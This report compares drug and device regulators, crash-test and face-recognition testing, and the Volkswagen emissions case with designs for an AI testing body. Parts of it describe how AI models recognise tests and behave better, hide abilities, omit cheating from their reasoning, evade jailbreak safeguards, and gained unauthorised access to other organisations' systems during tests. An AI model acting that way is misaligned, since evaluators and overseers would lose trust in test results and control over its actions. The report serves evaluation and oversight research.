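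After Phase 3, the company submits its data and a proposed label to the FDA. A team including physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists analyses the data and may reach a different conclusion from the company's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the reviewers consider whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the company can manufacture the drug properly. The agency can also inspect factories and trial records. It aims to decide within ten months, or six for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments.

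The FDA also decides how much evidence is enough. Its *Development & Approval Process* page still says that it generally expects two well-designed trials, to guard against chance and bias in the first. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a single trial by luck. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600. In February 2026, however, two of the agency's leaders changed the default to one trial plus supporting evidence, such as animal studies or results from related drugs. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) points out that the law has allowed this since 1997. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were worried about how the agency developed and announced the policy. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel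 Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that, since 2017, more approvals had already been based on one study than on any other number.

The FDA approves a drug if it judges that the benefits outweigh the known and potential risks for a particular group of patients, whether or not the drug is better than its rivals. But reviewers consider existing treatments, because patients with an otherwise untreatable disease may reasonably accept a more dangerous drug. Still, two companies can test their drugs on different patients with different endpoints, and both can win approval without anyone learning which drug works better. The main exception is generic drugs, which the FDA compares directly with the original to make sure patients can switch between them.

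### Monitoring after sale

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the highest rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 could go unseen in trials of 3,000 people, yet it would harm about 1,000 people if a million took the drug. So the FDA keeps collecting reports of harm from doctors, patients and companies after approval, and can require further trials. It can also change the label or take the drug off the market.

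The FDA relies on later trials most heavily in accelerated approval, a route it has offered since 1992 for serious diseases. It accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early sign (such as a shrinking tumour) that probably predicts a real benefit (such as longer survival). The company must then confirm the benefit after the drug goes on sale.

Companies have often been slow to do follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA is strongest just before a product goes on sale, when the company most needs its consent, and much weaker afterwards.

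### The TGA

Australia's TGA regulates medicines and medical devices, including software with a medical purpose. Companies generally have to enter a product in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before they can import, export or supply it. The TGA assesses medicines for quality, safety and efficacy. Devices must meet "essential principles" for safety and performance, and the manufacturer must hold evidence that they do.

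A device's risk class determines how closely anyone checks that evidence before sale. The class depends on what the device is for, who will use it and how it works. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how a class can become outdated. The TGA places software that predicts the course of a patient's illness in a low-risk class, so it needs no independent assessment before sale, even though doctors increasingly use such predictions to decide who gets treatment. The TGA plans to review the rule, but not until other countries consider a similar change.

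As a small market, Australia relies heavily on assessments done overseas. More than 85% of its medical devices, excluding the simplest self-certified ones, enter the market on the basis of overseas certification. This saves companies from repeating assessments and gets products to patients sooner, but a foreign assessor's mistake can carry over into Australia. The TGA also tests samples of medicines and devices in its own laboratories, including products already on sale, mainly to check whether they meet quality standards. The agency recovers most of its costs from industry through fees and charges.

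### The case for approving AI models before release

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of FDA drug regulation, and his co-author Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A rule that only requires developers to report their test results doesn't qualify, because the regulator can't stop the release. A licence that requires no tests doesn't qualify either.

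The combination changes what companies do long before the regulator makes a decision. Companies test more because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would demand of themselves. They also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since their future profits depend on products that still need approval. This incentive might be even stronger in AI, where developers release new models several times a year.

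AI Now, a research institute that is often critical of large technology companies, adds that approval would shift the burden of proof to companies. At present, journalists, researchers and underfunded agencies mostly have to show that an AI product has caused harm, often long after the event. Large companies can treat the resulting fines as an ordinary expense. Requiring good evidence before a product can be sold would give companies a much stronger reason to produce it.

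Approval can also produce knowledge that the market would not. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. Because the FDA assesses both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, reviewers can weigh its benefits against its risks. Debates about AI rules tend to focus on the risks and assume the benefits.

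The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes the most direct case for requiring approval of the underlying models. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It found that the models were at least as complex as the devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It recommends approval before release, audits by outside organisations, and powers for the regulator to examine the safety evidence for itself.

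### Cost, delay and dependence on industry

The writers Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call a licensing regime for AI a recipe for "technological stagnation". If a product turns out to be good, waiting for approval delays its benefits. An FDA review usually takes ten months, and models nearly saturated the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in eight, so a model could be out of date before a review at that pace ended.

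Approval may also protect large companies from competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a series of clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which few small firms can afford. Costs on that scale would matter less to developers that already spend far more on training a frontier model, but they could shut out smaller groups that adapt existing models. The institute suggests lighter rules for companies with few users.

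The regulator also needs money and experts, and both often come from the industry it regulates. The FDA had about 18,000 staff in 2022 and a budget of around $8 billion in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that companies' fees paid for about half of that budget, while AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the agency's work. The two figures probably cover different activities.

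These charges, called user fees, pay for enough reviewers to handle applications promptly. But the FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. AI Now sees this as a serious weakness. The Ada Lovelace Institute still recommends mandatory fees for AI developers, because an underfunded regulator would depend on industry in worse ways. Both can be right, since the danger comes less from the fee than from letting the companies that pay it negotiate the terms.

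### How a frontier model differs from a drug

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works for drugs because of several conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet, but they don't conclude that such regulation is impossible for AI.

The FDA's *Drug Approval Process* defines a drug by its intended use, and the agency approves each one for a particular purpose. But people use the same frontier model to write poems, diagnose illnesses and look for flaws in software. AI Now therefore thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications, such as a program that screens job applicants, better than the general models they are built on. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to approve the underlying model as well, because a fault in it can spread to every product that relies on it.

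Whether to test the model or the application built on it probably depends on the harm. A hiring program's fairness depends on how an employer uses it, so it makes sense to test the application. The risk that someone will use a model to break into a company's network depends largely on what the model can do, and criminals won't submit what they build for review, so in that case it makes more sense to test the model.

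Stating what general software is for also does little to limit what it does. Developers of digital scribes, which write up medical consultations, told the TGA that their products only summarise notes and so aren't medical devices. But users reported that the scribes often suggested diagnoses and treatments that the doctor had never mentioned.

Doctors know many of the ways a drug can do harm. They can measure liver damage, for example, and know what it leads to. Trials also include enough patients for reviewers to estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of comparable measures for catastrophic AI risks as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI models in the same way. Testers can also only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, financial regulators ran stress tests that did not include a large enough fall in house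 prices.

This objection is weaker for some risks than it was in 2024. In a simulated network, UK AISI can see directly whether a model completes an attack. Automated tests are also much cheaper to repeat than clinical trials. By the formula above, three million test conversations without a harmful answer would suggest a rate of no more than one in a million. But that estimate would hold only for conversations like those tested, and only if the model didn't behave better because it had recognised the test.

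For biological and chemical weapons, testers have to rely on substitutes such as exam questions. These resemble surrogate endpoints in drug trials, such as tumour shrinkage. A drug company can run a later trial to check whether patients whose tumours shrank also lived longer, but nobody can run a trial to check whether a high score on chemistry questions leads to more chemical attacks.

Most of a drug's side effects fall on the patient who takes it and hopes to benefit. With AI, the user may benefit while someone else is harmed, such as the victim of a cyberattack or a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects. A trial with volunteers would miss such harm, and the user has little reason to report it. Drug safety also depends on doctors, who have a duty to their patients, and on insurers, who can refuse to pay for a drug that doesn't help, while AI has few such checks.

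A national regulator also protects its own citizens less well against AI than against drugs. In the early 1960s the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused deformities in about 20,000 children worldwide. The refusal spared American families because a drug harms only those who take it and their unborn children. But if one country refused to approve a model, criminals elsewhere could still use it against that country's hospitals. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs.

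Approval just before sale would come too late for some of the risks from AI models. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves can copy an unreleased AI model, and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Testing can also be dangerous, as happened when OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face.

The FDA's procedure suggests a partial solution, since it requires permission for the first trial on people as well as for sale. An AI regulator could likewise require permission before a developer starts a large training run or gives a new model to its staff. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs and for the data centres that carry them out. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends only that developers notify the regulator of large training runs in advance. Under either rule, the regulator would need a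 way to catch developers who ignore it. Data centre owners could probably notice the training of a frontier model because it takes so much computing, but they would find it harder to spot someone modifying a finished model.

A drug has the same chemical structure ten years after approval, but developers often change an AI model after release. Customers can also train the model further on their own data, and the choice of scaffold can add many points to its benchmark score. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product.

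### Software that changes after approval

Medical software raised this problem before frontier models did. Regulators designed their procedures for what the TGA calls "locked" software, which stays the same until the manufacturer releases a new version. Manufacturers of medical devices must report significant changes to the TGA or to the body that certified the device. Reassessing a device after every change would be slow and expensive, especially if the software keeps learning as people use it.

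One answer is a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer agrees with the regulator before approval. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will develop, test and introduce them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking again. For example, the plan for a program that looks for tumours in breast scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer would need a new approval to use the program on lung scans, because that is a new use.

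The Ada Lovelace Institute lists such a plan among the documents that developers of high-risk medical software give the FDA. In July 2025 the TGA was still working with overseas regulators on what the plans could cover. It said its rules had not yet been tested against devices that change constantly, and that it can be hard to tell when such a device has changed significantly.

For a frontier model, a plan could cover small updates, such as a correction to a safety filter or a change that makes the model cheaper to run. It might require the developer to repeat a set of dangerous-capability tests after each update and to stop if the score rises by more than a fixed amount. That limit is difficult to choose. Suppose each version faces 400 fresh questions and can solve about half of them. The standard error of the difference between two versions is

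√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

With a limit of five points, about 8% of updates that changed nothing would exceed it by chance. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

Small changes can also add up. If each update raises the true score by three points, five updates raise it by 15, even though no single one exceeds the limit. The regulator should compare each update with the version it approved, not with the previous update. The FDA has had a similar problem with medical devices. It gives some devices a shorter review if they resemble one already on the market, and the Ada Lovelace Institute cites research showing that successive generations can drift away from the use the FDA first approved.

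Change plans therefore answer part of the objection that developers update AI models too often for approval to work. They suit frequent, minor changes whose effects a developer can predict and test, but not a new generation of models, because nobody can list in advance what those models will be able to do. A plan also binds only the company that signs it, so it wouldn't cover changes that other people make to an open-weight model.

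### What an AI testing body could borrow

The burden of proof is the part of drug regulation that transfers most easily to AI. A testing body could require developers to support their claims about a model, and mark a claim as unproven if they don't provide evidence. It could do this without the power to ban anything, though developers would then have less reason to cooperate. The FDA's power to block new drugs developed in stages. A 1906 law let the government act against mislabelled or adulterated drugs only once they were on sale. Congress required proof of safety before sale in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell see room for AI rules to develop gradually too, but warn that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from, which makes it risky to wait for one before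 strengthening the rules.

Agreed protocols would help with the selective reporting common in AI. The FDA knows about a trial before it starts, so a company can't easily run ten and show the agency only the best. AI developers can test a model in private as often as they like. A testing body could ask them to register each important safety test beforehand, with the endpoint, the token budget and the number of attempts, and to report the result whatever it is. The body would find it hard to detect unregistered tests without access to a developer's systems.

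Access to raw data would let the body check how a developer reached its conclusions. FDA reviewers analyse trial results themselves, and an AI body could do the same with complete records of test runs, which would help it find broken questions, grading mistakes and cheating. The FDA is a less useful model for publication. Confidentiality rules bar it from releasing information about drugs under review, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the FDA publishes only a summary of safety and effectiveness once it has approved a product. A body that wants people to compare models would have to publish more than that.

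Monitoring after release could work better for closed AI models than for drugs. The FDA depends partly on doctors choosing to report problems, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it and withdraw it from everyone at once. Such monitoring would raise privacy questions, and it wouldn't work for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The unfinished drug studies also suggest that a testing body should set deadlines for follow-up work and penalties for missing them.

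A single approval for general use would suit AI models poorly, because it would suggest that a model is safe for purposes nobody has tested. A testing body could instead report on specific questions, such as whether a model can complete a particular kind of cyberattack. It would also have to start testing before a model is released, because some of the danger arises before then.

The FDA's system, in which companies run the tests and the agency reviews the results, is a poor fit for comparing AI models. Repeating a Phase 3 trial would mean recruiting up to 3,000 patients and waiting one to four years, whereas repeating UK AISI's hacking tasks several times costs only a few thousand dollars per model. An AI testing body could therefore afford to run many tests itself, as crash-test programmes do with cars, and review developers' results for studies that only they can carry out.

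## Bodies that run identical tests on competing products

Crash-test programmes put each car through the same test and publish the scores, and the US standards institute NIST does the same for face recognition software. Drug regulators rarely work this way, although people who call for an "FDA for AI" often imagine an agency that does.

### Crash tests of new cars

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars. About 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Independent laboratories crash each model in the same ways, using dummies with sensors to measure the forces on the occupants. They also test its automatic braking on a track. Manufacturers can read the protocols in advance. Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years, so old and new ratings aren't directly comparable.

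Euro NCAP controls where its test cars come from, because the results would mean little if manufacturers could send in specially strengthened ones. Each assessment uses up to four cars. If the model is already on sale, Euro NCAP usually buys them anonymously from dealers and identifies them to the manufacturer only after they reach the laboratory, according to its *The Car Selection Explained*. If the model is not yet on sale, Euro NCAP picks cars at random at the factory or from a list of vehicle identification numbers.

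Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) penalises cheating. If inspectors find signs of a prototype part, such as a "sample" label, Euro NCAP repeats the test and withholds the rating until it has the new result. The manufacturer also loses the option of supplying a list for its next two models. No make may go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row.

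Whoever nominates a car model for Euro NCAP testing pays for the tests. This is often the manufacturer, but each Euro NCAP member organisation also sponsors at least one test a year, and the procedure is the same in both cases. A manufacturer can't put off a test indefinitely, because a member may take over if the model is still unrated six months after the first registrations.

The basic rating counts only safety equipment that is standard on the whole model range and excludes features that need a paid subscription. A manufacturer that expects three or four stars can pay for a second rating with an optional safety pack. It must still show the basic rating in its marketing, and at least half the cars it sells must have the pack. If an AI testing body published one score from a common scaffold and another from the developer's own, it could likewise accept the developer's scaffold only when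 many customers use it.

A tester can also buy access to a released AI model anonymously. But a closed model stays on the developer's servers, unlike a car that the tester takes away, so the developer could recognise the tester's account or change the model. Euro NCAP's laboratories check the software version on the car's own screen, whereas an AI tester usually has to trust the version name that the developer gives.

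Knowing the test in advance also helps a carmaker less than leaked questions help an AI developer, because a car that does well in a test crash will probably protect people in similar crashes on the road. Carmakers can still design for the test alone. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American body, ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top grade on the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top grade again, and some manufacturers had visibly strengthened only the driver's side. The institute then began rating the passenger's side as well.

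### Face recognition software

NIST has tested face recognition software continuously since 2017. Any developer may submit a compiled program with a standard interface, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST runs every program on its own computers, using secret photographs such as visa photos and police mugshots. It publishes the error rates under the developers' names. Each developer may submit a new version only every few months, which makes it hard to enter dozens of versions and keep whichever scores best by chance, as developers could on Chatbot Arena.

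NIST makes its results comparable by fixing one of two error rates and measuring the other. Each program gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the program miss fewer true matches but wrongly match more pairs of strangers. In an invented example, program A misses 1% of true matches and wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, while program B misses 2% but wrongly matches only one pair in a million. Neither is clearly better. If the tester raises A's threshold until it also wrongly matches only one pair in a million, A might miss 4% of true matches, which would make B the more accurate program at that error rate.

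A common test can reveal differences between products that developers' own results would not show. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers. Many programs wrongly matched photos of different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian or African American faces as for white faces, but the gap varied widely between programs. Some programs from Asian developers showed no large gap between Asian and white faces.

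AI safety tests involve a similar trade-off, because a model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones. A language model has no single threshold for the tester to adjust, so the tester has to report both refusal rates.

NIST's design works because the right answer is rarely in doubt and the software runs on an ordinary server. A frontier model's answers are often hard to mark, and the model needs many specialised chips to run. Its files are among the developer's most valuable secrets. CAISI has used NIST's approach with open-weight models by running them on its own servers, but most leading American models are closed.

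### The Volkswagen emissions case

For years, regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that detected the test from signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. There, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen installed such software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide.

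The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. They put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year after the results came out in 2014. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models.

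That month the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add unspecified tests to the standard ones. In the European Union, new models have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory since September 2017. EU officials had started work on the road test before the scandal. It was lenient at first, allowing cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Since 2020, national authorities have had to check cars already on the market, and the European Commission can fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

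AI testers can also vary their tests without notice and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Evaluation awareness is harder to defeat than Volkswagen's software, though, because that software relied on a handful of signals that a road test could change, while a language model can use clues from anywhere in its input. The threat of a fine would also do less to prevent the problem, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose.

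### Keeping laboratories consistent

When several laboratories share the testing, an apparent difference between two products may be a difference between laboratories. One safeguard is accreditation, in which an outside body, such as UKAS in Britain or NATA in Australia, regularly checks a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and records against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation shows that the laboratory can carry out a particular test competently, but not that the test is a good one.

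Organisers can also send the same sample to many laboratories, which is called proficiency testing. For example, they might send each laboratory a bottle of the same water and ask how much lead it contains. They then calculate a score for each laboratory:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / expected spread between laboratories

If the accepted value is 10 micrograms per litre and the expected spread is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.8 has a z-score of 3.6. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or more the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

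An open-weight AI model makes a good sample for such a comparison, because every laboratory can download identical files.

### What the Network's joint tests found

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a small comparison that institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran in October and November 2024. All three tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and on SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer.

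| Institute | GSM8K (accuracy) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, corrected from 89.9% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The first GSM8K results differed by more than five points, although all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and two used the same ones. After sharing code and records, the institutes traced the gap to token limits and to how their programs extracted the answer. For SQuAD2.0, they deliberately used different prompts. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two kept their instructions basic.

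The margins of error evidently didn't cover differences in method. The British and American SQuAD2.0 scores differ by 9.4 points, but their combined margin is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 points. These were simple question-and-answer tests and the teams met weekly, so institutes that tested agents separately, each with its own scaffold, would probably disagree more.

A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

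The third joint exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information, in English and up to eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained hidden instructions to send out private data, and the agent failed if it refused the request. The UK led a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

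In the main fraud and leakage tests, Singapore ran both models itself, with one simple scaffold and simulated tools. This removed most of the differences between institutes that the 2024 exercise had exposed, but it meant the tests couldn't show whether institutes working separately would now agree. People then marked the answers, and the researchers counted how often two AI judges disagreed with the human markers. The markers could see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

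Seah and colleagues call the models only A and B, and say the exercise was meant to improve methods, not to measure the models. It therefore produced no ranking that a buyer or government could use.

### The Network's guidance

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always mark every model's answers with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompt and settings for every model depends on the purpose of the test.

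Testers who adjust the setup should use separate questions for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the result, with a smaller share for tuning on large benchmarks. This split prevents testers from tailoring the setup to the final questions, but it makes the score less precise. On GPQA Diamond, using only a quarter of the questions (about 50) for the result would widen the 95% margin of error from about 6 points to about 12.

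Under the guidance, testers should also keep full records and compare early results with published scores, which can reveal a badly hosted model. The guidance sets no common token budget, scaffold or list of benchmarks, so two institutes could follow it carefully and still publish scores that aren't comparable. It doesn't cover agents, safeguards or how to interpret results. UK AISI says the Network will focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

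### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

Unlike the Network, CAISI has published scores for named competitors. According to NIST, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its reports on Chinese models include American models mainly for comparison.

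CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models about two months old. CAISI used one scaffold, fixed token limits and a list of benchmarks chosen in advance. It first reproduced one of the developer's own scores, as it later did with GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
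|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (coding) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

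To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Converted to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the models' abilities were 1,260 points for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 800 for DeepSeek V4. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

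The formula gives each model a single level of ability, which fits DeepSeek V4 poorly. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science and mathematics, but was 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, PortBench and abstract puzzles. "Eight months behind" is therefore an average that depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, which is reasonable, but a buyer who needs a model for mathematics would weight them differently. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick those that suited its conclusion, though it may still have chosen the wrong ones.

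Some of the test conditions are also open to criticism. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The model did much worse on PortBench than on the public coding test, but PortBench is unpublished, so outsiders can't check it. Every model had the same token limits, but these were low. By a weighted count, they were one million for hacking and PortBench and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. UK AISI's work on token budgets suggests that higher limits could have changed the gaps between models, though it doesn't show which models would have benefited.

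Assessments of the next major Chinese model depended even more on the test. The day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well behind the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Both results can be right, since users can prefer a model's answers even if it is weak at hacking.

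UK AISI and CAISI say the conditions weren't equal. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards, while Kimi K3 kept its own, though these didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3's hosting also limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench alone, but used several benchmarks for the other models. Scores on the same benchmark can also differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4% in the one CAISI published six days earlier, perhaps because of repeated runs or a different way of scoring.

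This comparison was fast and candid, but there is no guarantee of another. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and contrasts this with how the US government shares its crash-test results with the public.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium known for its tests of computing speed, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. Developers can practise on some of the prompts, but the rest are hidden. A group of specially trained AI models marks each response as acceptable or not, and people check a small share of the marks.

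The grade compares a system's rate of unacceptable responses with that of a reference, built from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the multiples, and the boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later test, imply a reference rate of 15.4%:

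| Grade | Compared with the reference | Unacceptable responses if the reference rate is 15.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 46.3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1–7.7% |
| Excellent | A fixed limit | Under 0.1% |

On that scale, a chatbot could give an unacceptable response to more than a fifth of the prompts and still be graded "Good". A system's grade can also change when the reference does. If the reference rate fell to 8%, a system that stayed at 14% would drop from "Good" to "Fair".

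In the first version of its benchmark, MLCommons graded 15 named systems. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The small open-weight model Gemma 2 9B did better than GPT-4o. Two models from the French company Mistral rose from Fair to Good when a filter checked their output, so the grade applies to the whole system, not just the model. The graded systems date from 2024, so the results don't show how today's frontier models would perform.

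AILuminate standardises the hazards, the prompts, the marking and the grades. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested. The working group behind AILuminate includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which gives developers a say in the test but also makes them more likely to accept the results. The first version used only single prompts and replies, so it didn't test how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation or as an agent. MLCommons is developing a separate standard for agents.

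The later test added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack than without one, and none did better than Good. MLCommons removed the systems' names from these results, so buyers can't tell which ones to avoid.

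## What a testing body must be able to see, and how it would protect it

The developer of a closed AI model decides how much of it outsiders see. That access determines what a testing body can honestly claim about the model.

### What each level of access can support

| Access | What the tester gets | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that any customer can use | How well the product does a task, and how often it refuses |
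| Safeguards off | The model without its filters, or with less training to refuse | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Reasoning text | The model's written working, which customers often see only in summary | Whether a pass involved open cheating or stated suspicion of a test |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the model, or tools to study and retrain it | Whether the model hides abilities or recognises tests without writing so |
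| Training records | Training data, computing use and earlier versions | Whether the model trained on the test questions |
| Internal incidents and staff | Logs, incident reports and private interviews | Whether the company follows its own safety policy, and what has gone wrong inside it |

Testers can learn little about a model's dangerous abilities through a public interface if the model refuses to use them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could therefore score lower than Sol on a hacking benchmark run through the public interface, even if it is better at hacking. A testing body needs a version without safeguards to measure ability, and the public version to measure how well the safeguards work.

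Reasoning text helps a tester see how a model reached its answer, though UK AISI found that models often left their cheating out of it. A tester with access to the weights can also check for hidden ability by briefly retraining the model. If its score on dangerous tasks rises from 50% to 80% after too little training to teach it anything new, the model was probably holding back. The tester doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the developer can offer a tool that retrains the model on its own servers.

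A testing body could learn things from training records that it can't learn from test results. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the model to game those benchmarks.

Sharing internal records can also reveal problems the developer has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering records for the evaluator METR, Anthropic staff found a set that their first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million records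 and found no others as serious.

Outsiders with access to internal systems can test a company's defences as well as its models. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

A tester can have some of the deeper kinds of access without the shallower ones. METR's later work at Anthropic included interviews and internal data but not unrestricted use of unreleased models. A testing body should list exactly what access it had, because "deep access" could mean many things.

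### Whether the tested model is the released one

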